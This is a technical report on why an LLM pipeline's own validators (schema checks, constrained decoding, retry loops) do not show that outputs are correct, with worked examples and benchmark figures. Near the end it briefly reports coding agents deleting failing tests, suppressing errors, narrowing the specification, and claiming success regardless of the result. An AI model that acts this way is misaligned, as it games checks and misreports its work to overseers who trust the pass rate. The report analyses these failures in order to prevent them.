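# Internal validators as evaluation metrics for LLM generation systems: what passing a system's own checks does and does not show

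## What internal validators check and what a pass rate claims

Developers use large language models (LLMs) to produce database records, shift reports, lesson plans, computer programs and other outputs that people and software rely on. A system that does this in one or more automated steps is a generation pipeline. Many pipelines contain an internal validator, which accepts or rejects each output. The pass rate is the share of outputs it accepts, and developers often report it as a measure of quality. How well it measures quality depends on what the validator checks and what it compares that with.

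Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. The prototype gave the model a whole log in one prompt and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each value with the name of its field. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the list of sections and fields that those readers and programs depend on.

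The two figures come from different checks. The 100% is format validity, meaning that a parser could read every output. The 0% is what Microsoft calls schema compliance, and it comes from a component that tested whether each required section existed, had entries in its lists and had its values filled in. Some sections lacked their subfields and others held empty lists, though a stakeholder could still "read the summaries and nod along". Neither figure measures factual accuracy, since the engineers say they were testing something more basic, and they ran every test on synthetic logs.

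They then traced each output field to its source and found that over half had one exact value already in the log, such as a timestamp or a severity level. In the rebuilt pipeline, ordinary code copies those fields, and the model handles only what needs interpretation, such as which section an event belongs in. Schema compliance rose to 47% on 15 synthetic logs. All the logs that still failed came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no system conditions, so the engineers made the pipeline write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing. Compliance rose to 73% and then to 100%.

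The copied fields matched their source in every test, but Microsoft gives no accuracy figure for the decisions left to the model. If the model overlooked a task in a handover note, the pipeline would record that it had reviewed the note and identified no follow-up, and the summary would pass.

### From request to accepted output

*ReqGenX* (Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with many stages before its final check. The pipeline starts from an old software requirements specification, a document setting out what a program must do, and derives the kind of working notes that usually precede such a document. Code converts the PDF to text and cuts it into sections. One model splits each section into single statements, and another scores the statements and sends weak sets back for revision. Three models vote on the type of each statement, and people settle the cases the vote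 leaves open. A model then writes a note from a template for that type. Finally, a judge model scores the note from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether the source statement supports everything in it. A note that scores 4 or more passes. Otherwise it enters a repair loop, going back with the judge's comments until it passes or the attempts run out.

Most checks are plainer than a judge model, and one short record is enough to show how the common kinds work. Suppose an operator writes: "14:20 pump P-7 leaking at the seal. 14:50 pump stopped. Night shift must replace seal before restart. Raise alarm if pressure falls below 4 bar." The pipeline returns:

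```
{
  "equipment": "P-1",
  "started": "14:20",
  "ended": "14:50",
  "status": "resolved",
  "follow_up": ["Routine check of pump"],
  "alarm_rule": "pressure > 4.0"
}
```

The record names the wrong pump, lists a broken seal as resolved, omits the instruction to replace it and reverses the alarm rule. It can still pass five kinds of check. Parsing tests whether the text can be read as JSON. A schema check compares the record with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values. Cross-field rules compare one part of the record with another. Compilation applies to outputs that are or contain code, such as the alarm rule here, and tests whether the code follows the rules of the programming language. A required-sections check tests whether the parts that readers need are present and filled.

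| Check | A slip it would catch | Why this record passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A missing bracket | The punctuation is right |
| Schema | A status of "fixed", or no end time | P-1 is on the site's list of pumps, and "resolved" is an allowed status |
| Cross-field rules | An end time before the start | 14:50 comes after 14:20, and a resolved event has an end time |
| Compilation | The misspelling "presure > 4.0" | The reversed comparison is legal code |
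| Required sections | An empty follow-up list | The list has an entry, though a useless one |

Vendors offer the first two as separate guarantees. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* explains that the older JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while the newer feature also ensures that a response fits the developer's schema, with no required field missing and no value outside a permitted list. A refusal, or a response cut off at the length limit, can still break the format. Constrained decoding can provide such guarantees by blocking any next piece of text that would violate the schema.

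Cross-field rules can check more than the toy example suggests. *OSynth* (2026) is a collection of synthetic meetings for testing how well models understand them. Its validator warns when a virtual meeting has a participant in the room or a speaker talks over himself, and leaves users to drop the meetings that fail. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, a generated task fails if it asks the agent to confirm a transaction number that the customer's private facts do not contain. *CXBench* describes such checks as establishing that the specification is consistent. Industry collaborators reviewed whether the encoded process rules were sensible.

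None of the five checks reads the operator's log. A sixth check, requiring the equipment's name to appear in the log entry, would have rejected P-1. The checks are therefore limited by the input they receive, and designers can partly relax that limit by giving them more. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets and runs an automatic text-matching test on every stored record. A person read a sample to judge the harder question of whether each quotation supports the value attached to it.

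The same project shows why the denominator matters. Its pipeline discards non-conforming rows before storing anything, so all stored rows conform. The paper therefore calls schema conformance a "design invariant", not an empirical question. A reader who saw that 100% in a results table could easily mistake it for a finding about the model. Learning about the model requires the counts from before the filter, which cover 706,220 extraction runs.

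### Three claims behind one number

People use a pass rate to support three claims: that the outputs are well formed, that they are correct for the requests that produced them, and that they work for the people who use them. A parser or schema check measures the first directly, but the other two need further evidence.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether replies fit a schema and whether their values were correct. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer that people had reviewed. In one example, the source supports the occupations "country music artist" and "composer", but a reply that lists "American country music artist" still passes every schema validator. On ordinary text, nearly all replies fitted the schema, while the best model got 83.0% of the values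 exactly right. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the same models may score higher with it on.

A correct output can also fail its users. The pump record could list the right pump, an open status, the order to replace the seal and an alarm that triggers below 4 bar, and still not help the night crew if they open the summary only after restarting the pump. Researchers test this third claim, that the output helps its users, least. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% evaluated anything centered on people and 15% did both.

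For decades, engineers have described this divide as one between verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that a product complies with each of its requirements, or "shall" statements. Validation shows that the product achieves its purpose in its intended environment, under realistic conditions and with typical users. Lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" Usage has never been uniform, and the slides' formal definitions, taken from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, limit validation to evaluating finished software against its requirements. By NASA's definitions, though, an internal validator does verification, despite its name, and only against requirements that someone has managed to write as rules. For example, none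 of the five checks above includes the requirement "The night crew must learn that the seal is broken."

### What validity means here

Psychologists faced a similar problem in testing people, because a score is easy to obtain but hard to interpret. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes several ways to justify an interpretation of a score. In a criterion-oriented study, the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the quality of interest for the same subjects, and computes the correlation. The study concerns predictive validity if the second measure is taken later, and concurrent validity if it is taken at about the same time. To establish content validity, the tester must show that the test items are a fair sample of the whole field of interest. Construct validity applies when no single measure defines the quality in question,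 as with anxiety, and the evidence must come from a pattern of results across many sources.

These kinds of validity also apply to a validator. To test criterion validity, an investigator compares the validator's verdicts with an expert's verdicts on the same outputs. If the pass rate is 100%, the validator's verdicts never vary, so they can't correlate with the expert's. Content validity depends on whether the rules cover what matters in the output or only the fields that are easy to check. "Usefulness" and "quality" are constructs, and no single rule or expert label is enough to measure them.

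Cronbach and Meehl also caution that the outside criterion may be no better than the test. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch. An automatic check can likewise come to be trusted over the outside criterion, but only after someone has compared the two.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguishes between the internal and external validity of experiments. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalizes to. Internal validity is therefore about cause and effect, and has no special connection with internal validators.

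*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) keeps the strict meanings. Other writing on AI uses the terms more loosely. For example, *The Gold in Bias* (2026) counts data quality and adherence to standards as internal validity, and treats scores on public benchmarks as partial indicators of external validity. The following sections use "external validity" more broadly than Campbell and Stanley did, to include agreement between a pipeline's internal score and an outside measure, meaning a judgment made independently of the pipeline's validators. Cronbach and Meehl would have called that agreement criterion validity.

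In ReqGenX, nearly all the notes passed the pipeline's own judge after revision. Prometheus, a stricter language model outside the revision loop, passed between 54.8% and 97.1% of them, depending on the source document and the model that wrote the notes. The gap shows that the internal judge was more lenient than Prometheus, but it doesn't establish which standard was right, because Prometheus is also a language model.

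A validator's independence from the system it scores matters as much as its strictness. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used an LLM evaluator to reorder search systems' results. Human assessors agreed that the reordering helped. But when the same evaluator also did the scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 when scored using human labels.

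*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the psychologists' categories to AI evaluation and gives a practical rule: the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. In the paper's example, a system's score on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is reasonable support for the claim that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak support for the claim that it reasons like a human expert. A narrow measurement can still support a narrow claim, so by this rule Microsoft's first 100% was valid as long as it meant only that the outputs parse.

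### The arithmetic of a pass rate

Let p be the pass rate and q the accepted-error share, the fraction of accepted outputs that fail the intended task. The share of all outputs that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q). If the validator never rejects a correct output, this is also the share of all outputs that are correct.

A pipeline that handles 1,000 requests with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 accepts 500 outputs, of which 450 are correct and 50 are wrong. If a change raises p to 0.8 and q to 0.5, the pipeline accepts 800 outputs, of which 400 are correct and 400 are wrong. The share of requests that yield a correct accepted output falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and users receive eight times as many accepted errors. A dashboard that tracked only p would show a large improvement. The change would raise the correct share only if q stayed below 1 − 0.45/0.8, or about 0.44.

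Because q cannot be negative, the correct share is at most p, provided the validator rejects nothing correct. A low pass rate is then strong evidence of problems, but with a high one the correct share could still be anywhere from zero to p. The assumption that the validator rejects nothing correct needs its own check. In Microsoft's rebuilt pipeline, the failing summaries all came from shifts with no conditions to report, so an empty section there may have been accurate, though ambiguous to the reader.

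Singh and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of q. For GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, 99.3% of replies passed the schema check and 46.9% matched the reference answer in every value, so q is about 0.53. The matching is strict: writing "United States" instead of "American" counts as an error, as does listing items in a different order. A looser standard would lower q without changing the pass rate. Both percentages are also weighted averages that favor complex schemas.

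A validator's error rate also differs from q, because q depends on how many of the notes it checks are bad. Ayon and colleagues compared candidate judges with human labels, and the one they chose, Google's Gemma 3, accepted 29% of the notes people had marked as bad and rejected 13% of those marked as good. If one note in ten is bad, a judge with those rates accepts 29 bad notes and 783 good ones per thousand, and q is under 4%. If half are bad, the same judge accepts 145 bad notes and 435 good ones, and q is seven times higher, at 25%. It also rejects 65 good notes, so p(1 − q) is 0.435, while the true share of good notes is 0.5.

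## Output forced into a schema: correct form, wrong content

Some pipelines pass their schema check every time because software stops the model from writing anything that would fail it. This technique, called constrained decoding, acts on tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks that a language model builds text from. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one.

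In constrained decoding, a program compiles the schema into a grammar before generation begins. The grammar is a set of rules that determines which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid output. At each step, the decoder masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, renormalizes the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and samples from them. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token as P/Z, where P is its original probability and Z is the total probability the model had given to all the allowed tokens.

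Suppose the model is filling in the pump record's status field, where the schema permits only "open" and "resolved", and treat each word as one token. The model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.70, "resolved" 0.18 and "open" 0.12. The mask removes "unclear", so Z is 0.30, and dividing by Z raises "resolved" to 0.60 and "open" to 0.40. The finished record will probably list the leak as resolved, and it won't show that the model gave most of its probability to a word the schema forbids.

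The pass rate of such a pipeline is 100% by construction. A model that assigned its probabilities at random would score the same as the best model available, provided its output ended before the length limit, so the pass rate is no use for choosing between them. Commercial services sometimes fall short of the guarantee. When Singh and colleagues asked providers to enforce the schema on 115 tasks based on meeting transcripts, compliance rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The share of correct values changed little, ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.3 across the three models tested.

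### Masking is not the same as choosing among valid outputs

A mask ensures that the output is valid, but it also affects which valid output appears. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B the other 10%. Only 1% of its continuations from A fit the schema, while all of its continuations from B do. If developers let the model write freely and kept only the valid outputs, which statisticians call conditioning on validity, those from A would make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of everything written and those from B would make up 0.1. A's share of the valid outputs would then be 0.009/0.109, or about 8%.

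With masking, by contrast, the decoder picks A 90% of the time, because a valid output can start with either A or B and the mask blocks neither. The mask then restricts the rest of the text to the 1% of continuations that the schema allows.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described this distortion and what an exact method would need. The decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without constraints from that point, would produce a valid output. Masking in effect replaces that chance with 1 whenever it is above zero. Park, Wang and colleagues asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, just 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model started with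 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that gives the 17 valid strings equal probability. Masking produces 00000 half the time, when it should appear once in 17.

The distortion can raise a pass rate without increasing the number of correct outputs. Suppose, in the earlier example, that every valid output from B is correct and every valid output from A is wrong.

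| Procedure | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are correct | Requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write freely and discard invalid outputs | 10.9% | 92% | 10% |
| Mask | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Write freely and retry until an output is valid | 100% | 92% | 92% |

Masking raises the pass rate from 10.9% to 100% without increasing the number of requests answered correctly. Requests that used to fail visibly now produce valid but wrong output. Retrying until the output is valid samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on validity, but it takes about nine attempts per request here and can take impractically many with a strict grammar and a long output.

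The table also shows how Park and colleagues' finding fits with an apparently opposite one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning are held fixed and the schema permits that answer. Masking divides the probability of any valid output by a series of Z values, none of which exceeds 1, so that probability can only rise or stay the same. The proof compares masking with free writing, the table's first row, while Park and colleagues' complaint concerns the comparison with the third row.

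Researchers have proposed several corrections. Park and colleagues' own method records how much probability led to invalid text in earlier samples, and it approaches the exact distribution as samples accumulate. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) argues that earlier methods failed to combine guaranteed validity, steady convergence and speed, and proposes another sampler. The correction in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) reduced the error by 14% on a test with nested brackets but can increase it on finite JSON schemas. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which may also favor wrong content.

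### Fields with no room for "unknown"

Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't apply when the schema excludes the correct answer. This happens whenever the source doesn't contain the value for a required field and the schema has no way to record that it's missing. The decoder can't skip the field, so it fills in some permitted value.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent such values. The test showed thirteen models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and asked how people were reacting. The models answered in one of three formats: a few sentences of prose, a JSON schema that allowed "insufficient_evidence" or an empty value, or a JSON schema with required fields and neither of those options. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers and in none of its answers when the schema let it decline. When the schema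 required an answer, it invented one in all 40 trials, reporting that opinion was mixed and listing themes from replies it had not seen.

In those trials, the schema appeared only in the prompt. Usman then enforced it with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. They invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials without an exit and in 100% with one. Although every relevant field allowed the exit, none of the models used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. An "unknown" option therefore lets a model answer accurately, but developers still have to test whether their model uses it.

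The experiment doesn't show that the form caused every invention. All nine open-weight models in the main test also invented reactions in prose, at rates from 65% to 100%, so a schema could make most of them only slightly worse. GPT-5.5 offers the clearest contrast. On 20 support tickets whose phone calls nobody had transcribed, it also invented a value every time for the required sentiment field, where a fixed list of values left no room for a disclaimer. In the customer quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. Both sets of inputs were synthetic because the design requires cases in which the evidence is certainly missing.

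On these tasks, pass rates rank models that invent content above models that don't. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained in prose why it couldn't honestly fill in the required fields about the post, so it invented nothing but failed every schema check. GPT-5.5 filled in the form with made-up content every time. Requiring a field catches omitted values but can lead a model to invent them. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, avoids this misranking by scoring two errors separately: omitting a value that the source contains, and supplying a value where the correct entry is empty.

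Constrained decoding can also make a model choose the wrong action. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small models a request and ten tools, and asked them to name the right tool or answer "None". The grammar always permitted "None", but constrained decoding still lowered accuracy on requests that needed no tool in four of six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 points compared with free generation. Accuracy on requests that did need a tool went up. A developer who tested only requests that needed a tool would therefore see an improvement, even though users would see more calls to irrelevant tools.

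### Form and content measured side by side

The gap between valid and correct outputs was already large in 2024, when *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues) tested how well models translate planning problems from English into a formal language that planning software can read. A problem might describe, for example, how a robot hand should restack some blocks. Earlier studies had counted a translation as correct if the software could find a plan for it. However, the software can also find a plan when the translation describes the wrong problem. If the user asks for one tower of three blocks and the translation specifies three separate blocks, the software will still find a plan.

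Zuo and colleagues therefore turned each translation and its reference answer into graphs of objects and relations and tested whether the graphs matched. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best score, from a model trained on the task, was 34.2%. These models are now old, but tests from 2026 show the same kind of gap on more ordinary tasks.

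Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, built the OrderBench benchmark around a restaurant with a seven-item menu. A model reads a customer's request and returns an object that lists the items, any dietary limits and a decision to accept the order, reject it or ask a question. The benchmark has 300 requests in ten equal categories, including simple orders, allergies, unavailable items and changes that apply to only part of an order. Li ran four open-weight models on all 300 requests in two modes. In one, the prompt contained the schema and asked for JSON. In the other, the provider also enforced the schema.

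One request reads "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." The correct object and the one that Qwen3-30B returned in schema mode look like this in simplified form:

```
Correct:   {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]}
           {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}

Returned:  {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}
```

The returned object passes because the restaurant sells vegan bowls, 2 is an acceptable quantity and avocado is an available addition. But the object wrongly adds avocado to both bowls, so the kitchen would make two bowls with avocado. A program can find this mistake only by comparing the object with the customer's words, which the schema doesn't contain. Other valid outputs were more dangerous. For example, Gemma 2 accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

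Li counts an order as a semantic success only if the decision, items, quantities, changes and dietary limits all match the reference answer. An unsafe acceptance is an order the model accepts even though the order conflicts with an allergy or diet, or includes something the restaurant doesn't offer. Each cell in the table below shows the result with the prompt alone, then with the schema enforced.

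| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

With schema enforcement on, all four models have a 100% pass rate, but their semantic success ranges from 2.0% to 81.3%. Some of the semantic failures are harmless, such as leaving out a default size. GPT-OSS correctly decided whether to accept, reject or ask in 98.7% of cases, so nearly all its failures were in the details of the order.

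The table also contains the best argument for enforcing schemas. Enforcement removed every invalid output from Llama and Gemma, the two weaker models that had produced them. It also reduced unsafe acceptances by 5.0 points for Llama (95% interval 2.0 to 8.0) and 3.3 points for Gemma (1.0 to 6.0). Chance would not readily explain these reductions, but it could explain Llama's gain in semantic success. Li recommends keeping the schema and adding a program that checks each order against the menu and the safety rules.

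OrderBench is small and synthetic. The wording of the requests came from templates, every conversation lasted one turn, and Li used one prompt and one provider, so the percentages don't estimate how often a real restaurant's system would fail. They do show that four systems with identical pass rates can differ greatly.

Singh and colleagues' larger benchmark shows that the gap grows as the source gets harder. The best value accuracy (the share of individual values exactly right) fell from 83.0% on ordinary text to 67.2% on documents that had started as images and 23.7% on recorded meetings. Every model received text, machine-read from the images and accurately transcribed from the meetings, so the models' own image or audio processing can't explain the fall. The researchers attribute the meetings' difficulty to their length. In one meeting, the participants described a target market aged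 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", a valid value that nobody had mentioned.

Exact matching exaggerates the problem for meetings, where people can phrase the same fact in many ways. A measure that gives partial credit for shared words raises the leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 23.7% to 46.4%. There were also only 115 meeting tasks, but schema compliance would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for them. Nemotron 3 Nano complied 99.1% of the time and got 15.2% of the values right, while Gemini got the most values right but complied only 86.0% of the time.

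### Totals that mix form with content

Benchmarks often combine several measures into one score, so a high pass rate can raise the total even when readers never see it separately. Singh and colleagues rank models by the unweighted average of seven scores. Four measure structure: whether the reply fits the schema, whether the expected fields are present, how closely the set of fields matches the reference, and whether each value has the right type, such as number or text. The other three measure content through value accuracy, the softer word-overlap measure, and the share of replies in which every value is correct. A model that returned perfectly structured replies in which every value was wrong would score 4/7, or 0.57.

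In the overall table, the structural scores for schema compliance and type correctness are identical to three decimal places for all 21 models, so the average effectively counts one result twice.

This changes the order at the top, with GPT-5.4 first at 0.870 and GLM-4.7 second at 0.861, although GLM-4.7 has the higher value accuracy (0.804 against 0.798). Averaging the two groups of scores separately shows where GPT-5.4's lead comes from.

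| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four structural scores | 0.989 | 0.962 |
| Average of three content scores | 0.712 | 0.727 |
| Published total | 0.870 | 0.861 |

If the models were ranked by content scores alone, GPT-5.4 would drop from first place to fourth. The differences are small, and a user whose software crashes on malformed replies might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4. But that user needs separate averages for form and content, because they can't tell from the total that GPT-5.4 was better at form and slightly worse at content.

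The researchers also have a stake in the ranking, since their email addresses are at interfaze.ai and a model called Interfaze-Beta is in sixth place. The averaging doesn't seem to favor that model, which would rank fifth on value accuracy alone.

### When the constraint changes the answer

In the cases so far, the schema has mostly hidden errors that the model would have made anyway. Enforcing a schema can also change how many errors the model makes, and researchers disagree about whether it usually increases or reduces them.

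Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, proposes measuring this with the wrong-valid-schema rate, the share of all outputs that fit the schema but fail the task. It equals p × q, where p is the pass rate and q is the accepted-error share. Ray tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on 1,000 short problems each. The table compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema that had room only for the answer.

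| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Contains the right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Fits the schema and is right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong-valid-schema rate | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Under the schema, the models gave far fewer right answers, but the number that software could use fell only slightly, because many of the earlier right answers were in malformed JSON. The main change was in how outputs failed. Without the schema, a parser would have caught 38.5% of outputs, which someone could then have retried or investigated. With it, the parser would have caught none, and almost nine in ten outputs were valid JSON with wrong answers.

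In Ray's second test, one of the models turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema whether or not the software enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a request for 30 minutes with someone named Leo became a valid entry for 180 minutes, with the date, time, person and topic all correct.

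That drop does not necessarily contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof, even though the requested entry was the same in both conditions, because the proof applies to exact sequences of tokens. An implementation of the schema that fixes the order of the fields or the spacing can block the form in which the model would have written the correct entry, leaving only forms in which the model is less reliable. In Ray's tests, however, one of the three small models, SmolLM2, got more answers right under the schema, and its accuracy differed between two programs for running it.

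Larger models have given mixed results. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested function calls, in which a model names a piece of software to run and supplies its inputs. Enforcing the schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that were validly formatted from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that the model had already got the extra correct calls right but had written them in a form the parser couldn't read. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid calls without enforcement, and adding it did not change their accuracy.

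On school mathematics problems, however, Verma found that enforcing JSON, rather than merely asking for it, lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models and reached a more favorable conclusion. When they kept the prompt and expected format the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation. They attribute most reported losses to comparisons that also changed the prompt or format. In their tests, the models always had room to reason, either in a JSON field or in free text beforehand.

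Lee's experiment with tool choice shows how comparing constrained with free generation can mislead. A grammar determines both when an output ends and which tokens it may contain, so Lee measured the two effects separately. For the smallest model working in Korean, ending the answer after one line lowered accuracy on requests that needed no tool by 20.0 points, and restricting the answer to the listed names raised it by 19.5. A simple comparison would have shown a change of half a point. In 545 of the 698 cases where the restriction turned a wrong answer into a correct "None", the unrestricted output had contained no readable answer, so the restriction mostly fixed the format, not the model's judgment.

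A constraint can improve content when it includes information about the answer. One of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks was to join the last letters of four names, and requiring exactly four letters in the answer corrected some wrong answers. Across their tests, such rules improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. A schema that listed only the pumps named in the operator's log would improve the pump record in the same way, though it would still permit the wrong pump if the log named two.

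The most common remedy for the losses is to let the model work freely first and apply the schema afterwards. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that this should help because once a draft contains the answer, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the schema requires, so the mask has less to remove. In Ray's small study of four models, drafting first gave 40.7% correct, usable answers, against 26.8% for an enforced answer-only schema. For the calendar task, Ray had a program repackage the entries that the model had written without enforcement. All 200 were valid and 91.5% were correct, the same share as before, but the other 17 still booked the wrong meeting.

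## Repair loops: retrying until the validator accepts

Constrained decoding can enforce only rules that software can apply while the model is still writing. Half a program isn't enough to determine whether the finished program will pass its tests, and some schemas are too large for the decoder. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024), in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, worked with a schema for Amazon's cloud services that has more than 200,000 lines and uses features that OpenAI's structured-output mode didn't support.

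A repair loop, like the one in ReqGenX, applies such rules after the model has produced a complete output. If the validator rejects the output, the program sends the error message back to the model, usually with the faulty output, and asks for a correction. The loop stops when an output passes or the attempts run out.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this arrangement the Self-Heal pattern, and *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) calls it Critique and Repair. *Hybrid AI Patterns* also explains that retrying without the message achieves nothing at temperature zero, because the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives the same reply to the same prompt. At higher temperatures, a program can retry without any message. In the retry-based systems that *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the program discards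 each failed output and samples a new one until one passes.

### A critic that no argument can sway

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook for engineers, gives the repair loop in a few lines of code, which run the tests, show the model the failures, apply its fix and repeat. He calls the test runner an "incorruptible critic" and writes that, unlike a language model acting as judge, "it cannot be persuaded or fooled". He advises using a deterministic check wherever one exists. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) similarly treats deterministic and rule-based checks as the ones under which a loop can run unattended.

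Roitman is right that nobody can persuade a compiler. It returns the same result for the same code, however confidently the model defends its work, whereas a judge model may not. But a deterministic check can still pass an output that fails the task, as five did with the pump record. As *VReAct* (2026) puts it, "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checks that run the code have the same limit.

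In its table of checks, the handbook recommends unit tests where they "exist and are correct", and it later warns that loops exploit gaps in their checks. For example, a coding agent can delete the failing test or suppress the error output. It can also solve an easier version of the problem that happens to pass, which Roitman calls specification narrowing.

This can happen even when an agent isn't cheating. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code for a company's planning software. A wrong field name raised an error that the agent could fix, but a breach of company policy usually raised none. In one case the agent assumed, without any evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. It wrote code based on that assumption, and the code worked. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not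 it had done the task.

### Retrying without a message

The effect of retries is easiest to calculate when each attempt is independent of the others. Suppose the validator accepts every correct output, and each attempt is correct with probability g, wrong but accepted with probability h, and otherwise rejected.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − g − h, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − g − h)^k. The pass rate is therefore

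p = 1 − (1 − g − h)^k.

The probability that the first pass comes on attempt j and is correct is (1 − g − h)^(j−1) × g, since the first j − 1 attempts must fail. The probability that it comes on attempt j and is an error is the same expression with h in place of g. The ratio of the two is g to h at every attempt, so the correct share of accepted outputs stays at g/(g + h) however long the loop runs. In the report's earlier notation, retries raise p but do not change q.

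With g = 0.2 and h = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Requests answered correctly | Requests ending in an accepted error | Correct share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% | 28% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 32% | 67% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one more than triples both the number of correct answers and the number of accepted errors. Visible failures, which a person can deal with, fall from 70 in 100 requests to three, but 32 requests now return wrong answers marked as passed. Whether ten attempts are better than one depends on how much more harm an accepted error does than a visible failure.

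The pass rate can't settle the matter, because it depends only on the sum g + h, and h depends on the validator as much as on the model. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes the checker for a task without seeing a reference answer, and the model's instructions prohibit a checker that always passes. With such a checker, h would equal 1 − g, and the loop would always stop after its first attempt. Weak checks have milder versions of the same fault. For example, Palavalli and Santolucito point out that an empty file always satisfies the cloud schema.

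Real requests also differ in difficulty, so even blind retries can lower the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose half the requests are easy, with g = 0.8 and h = 0, and half are hard, with g = 0.05 and h = 0.15. After one attempt, the pipeline has accepted an output for 50% of requests, and 85% of those outputs are correct. After ten attempts, it has accepted an output for 95% of requests, and 65% are correct. The share falls even though the model has become no worse at any request, because most easy requests pass on the first attempt and later passes come largely from hard requests, where most passes are errors.

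### What the error message changes

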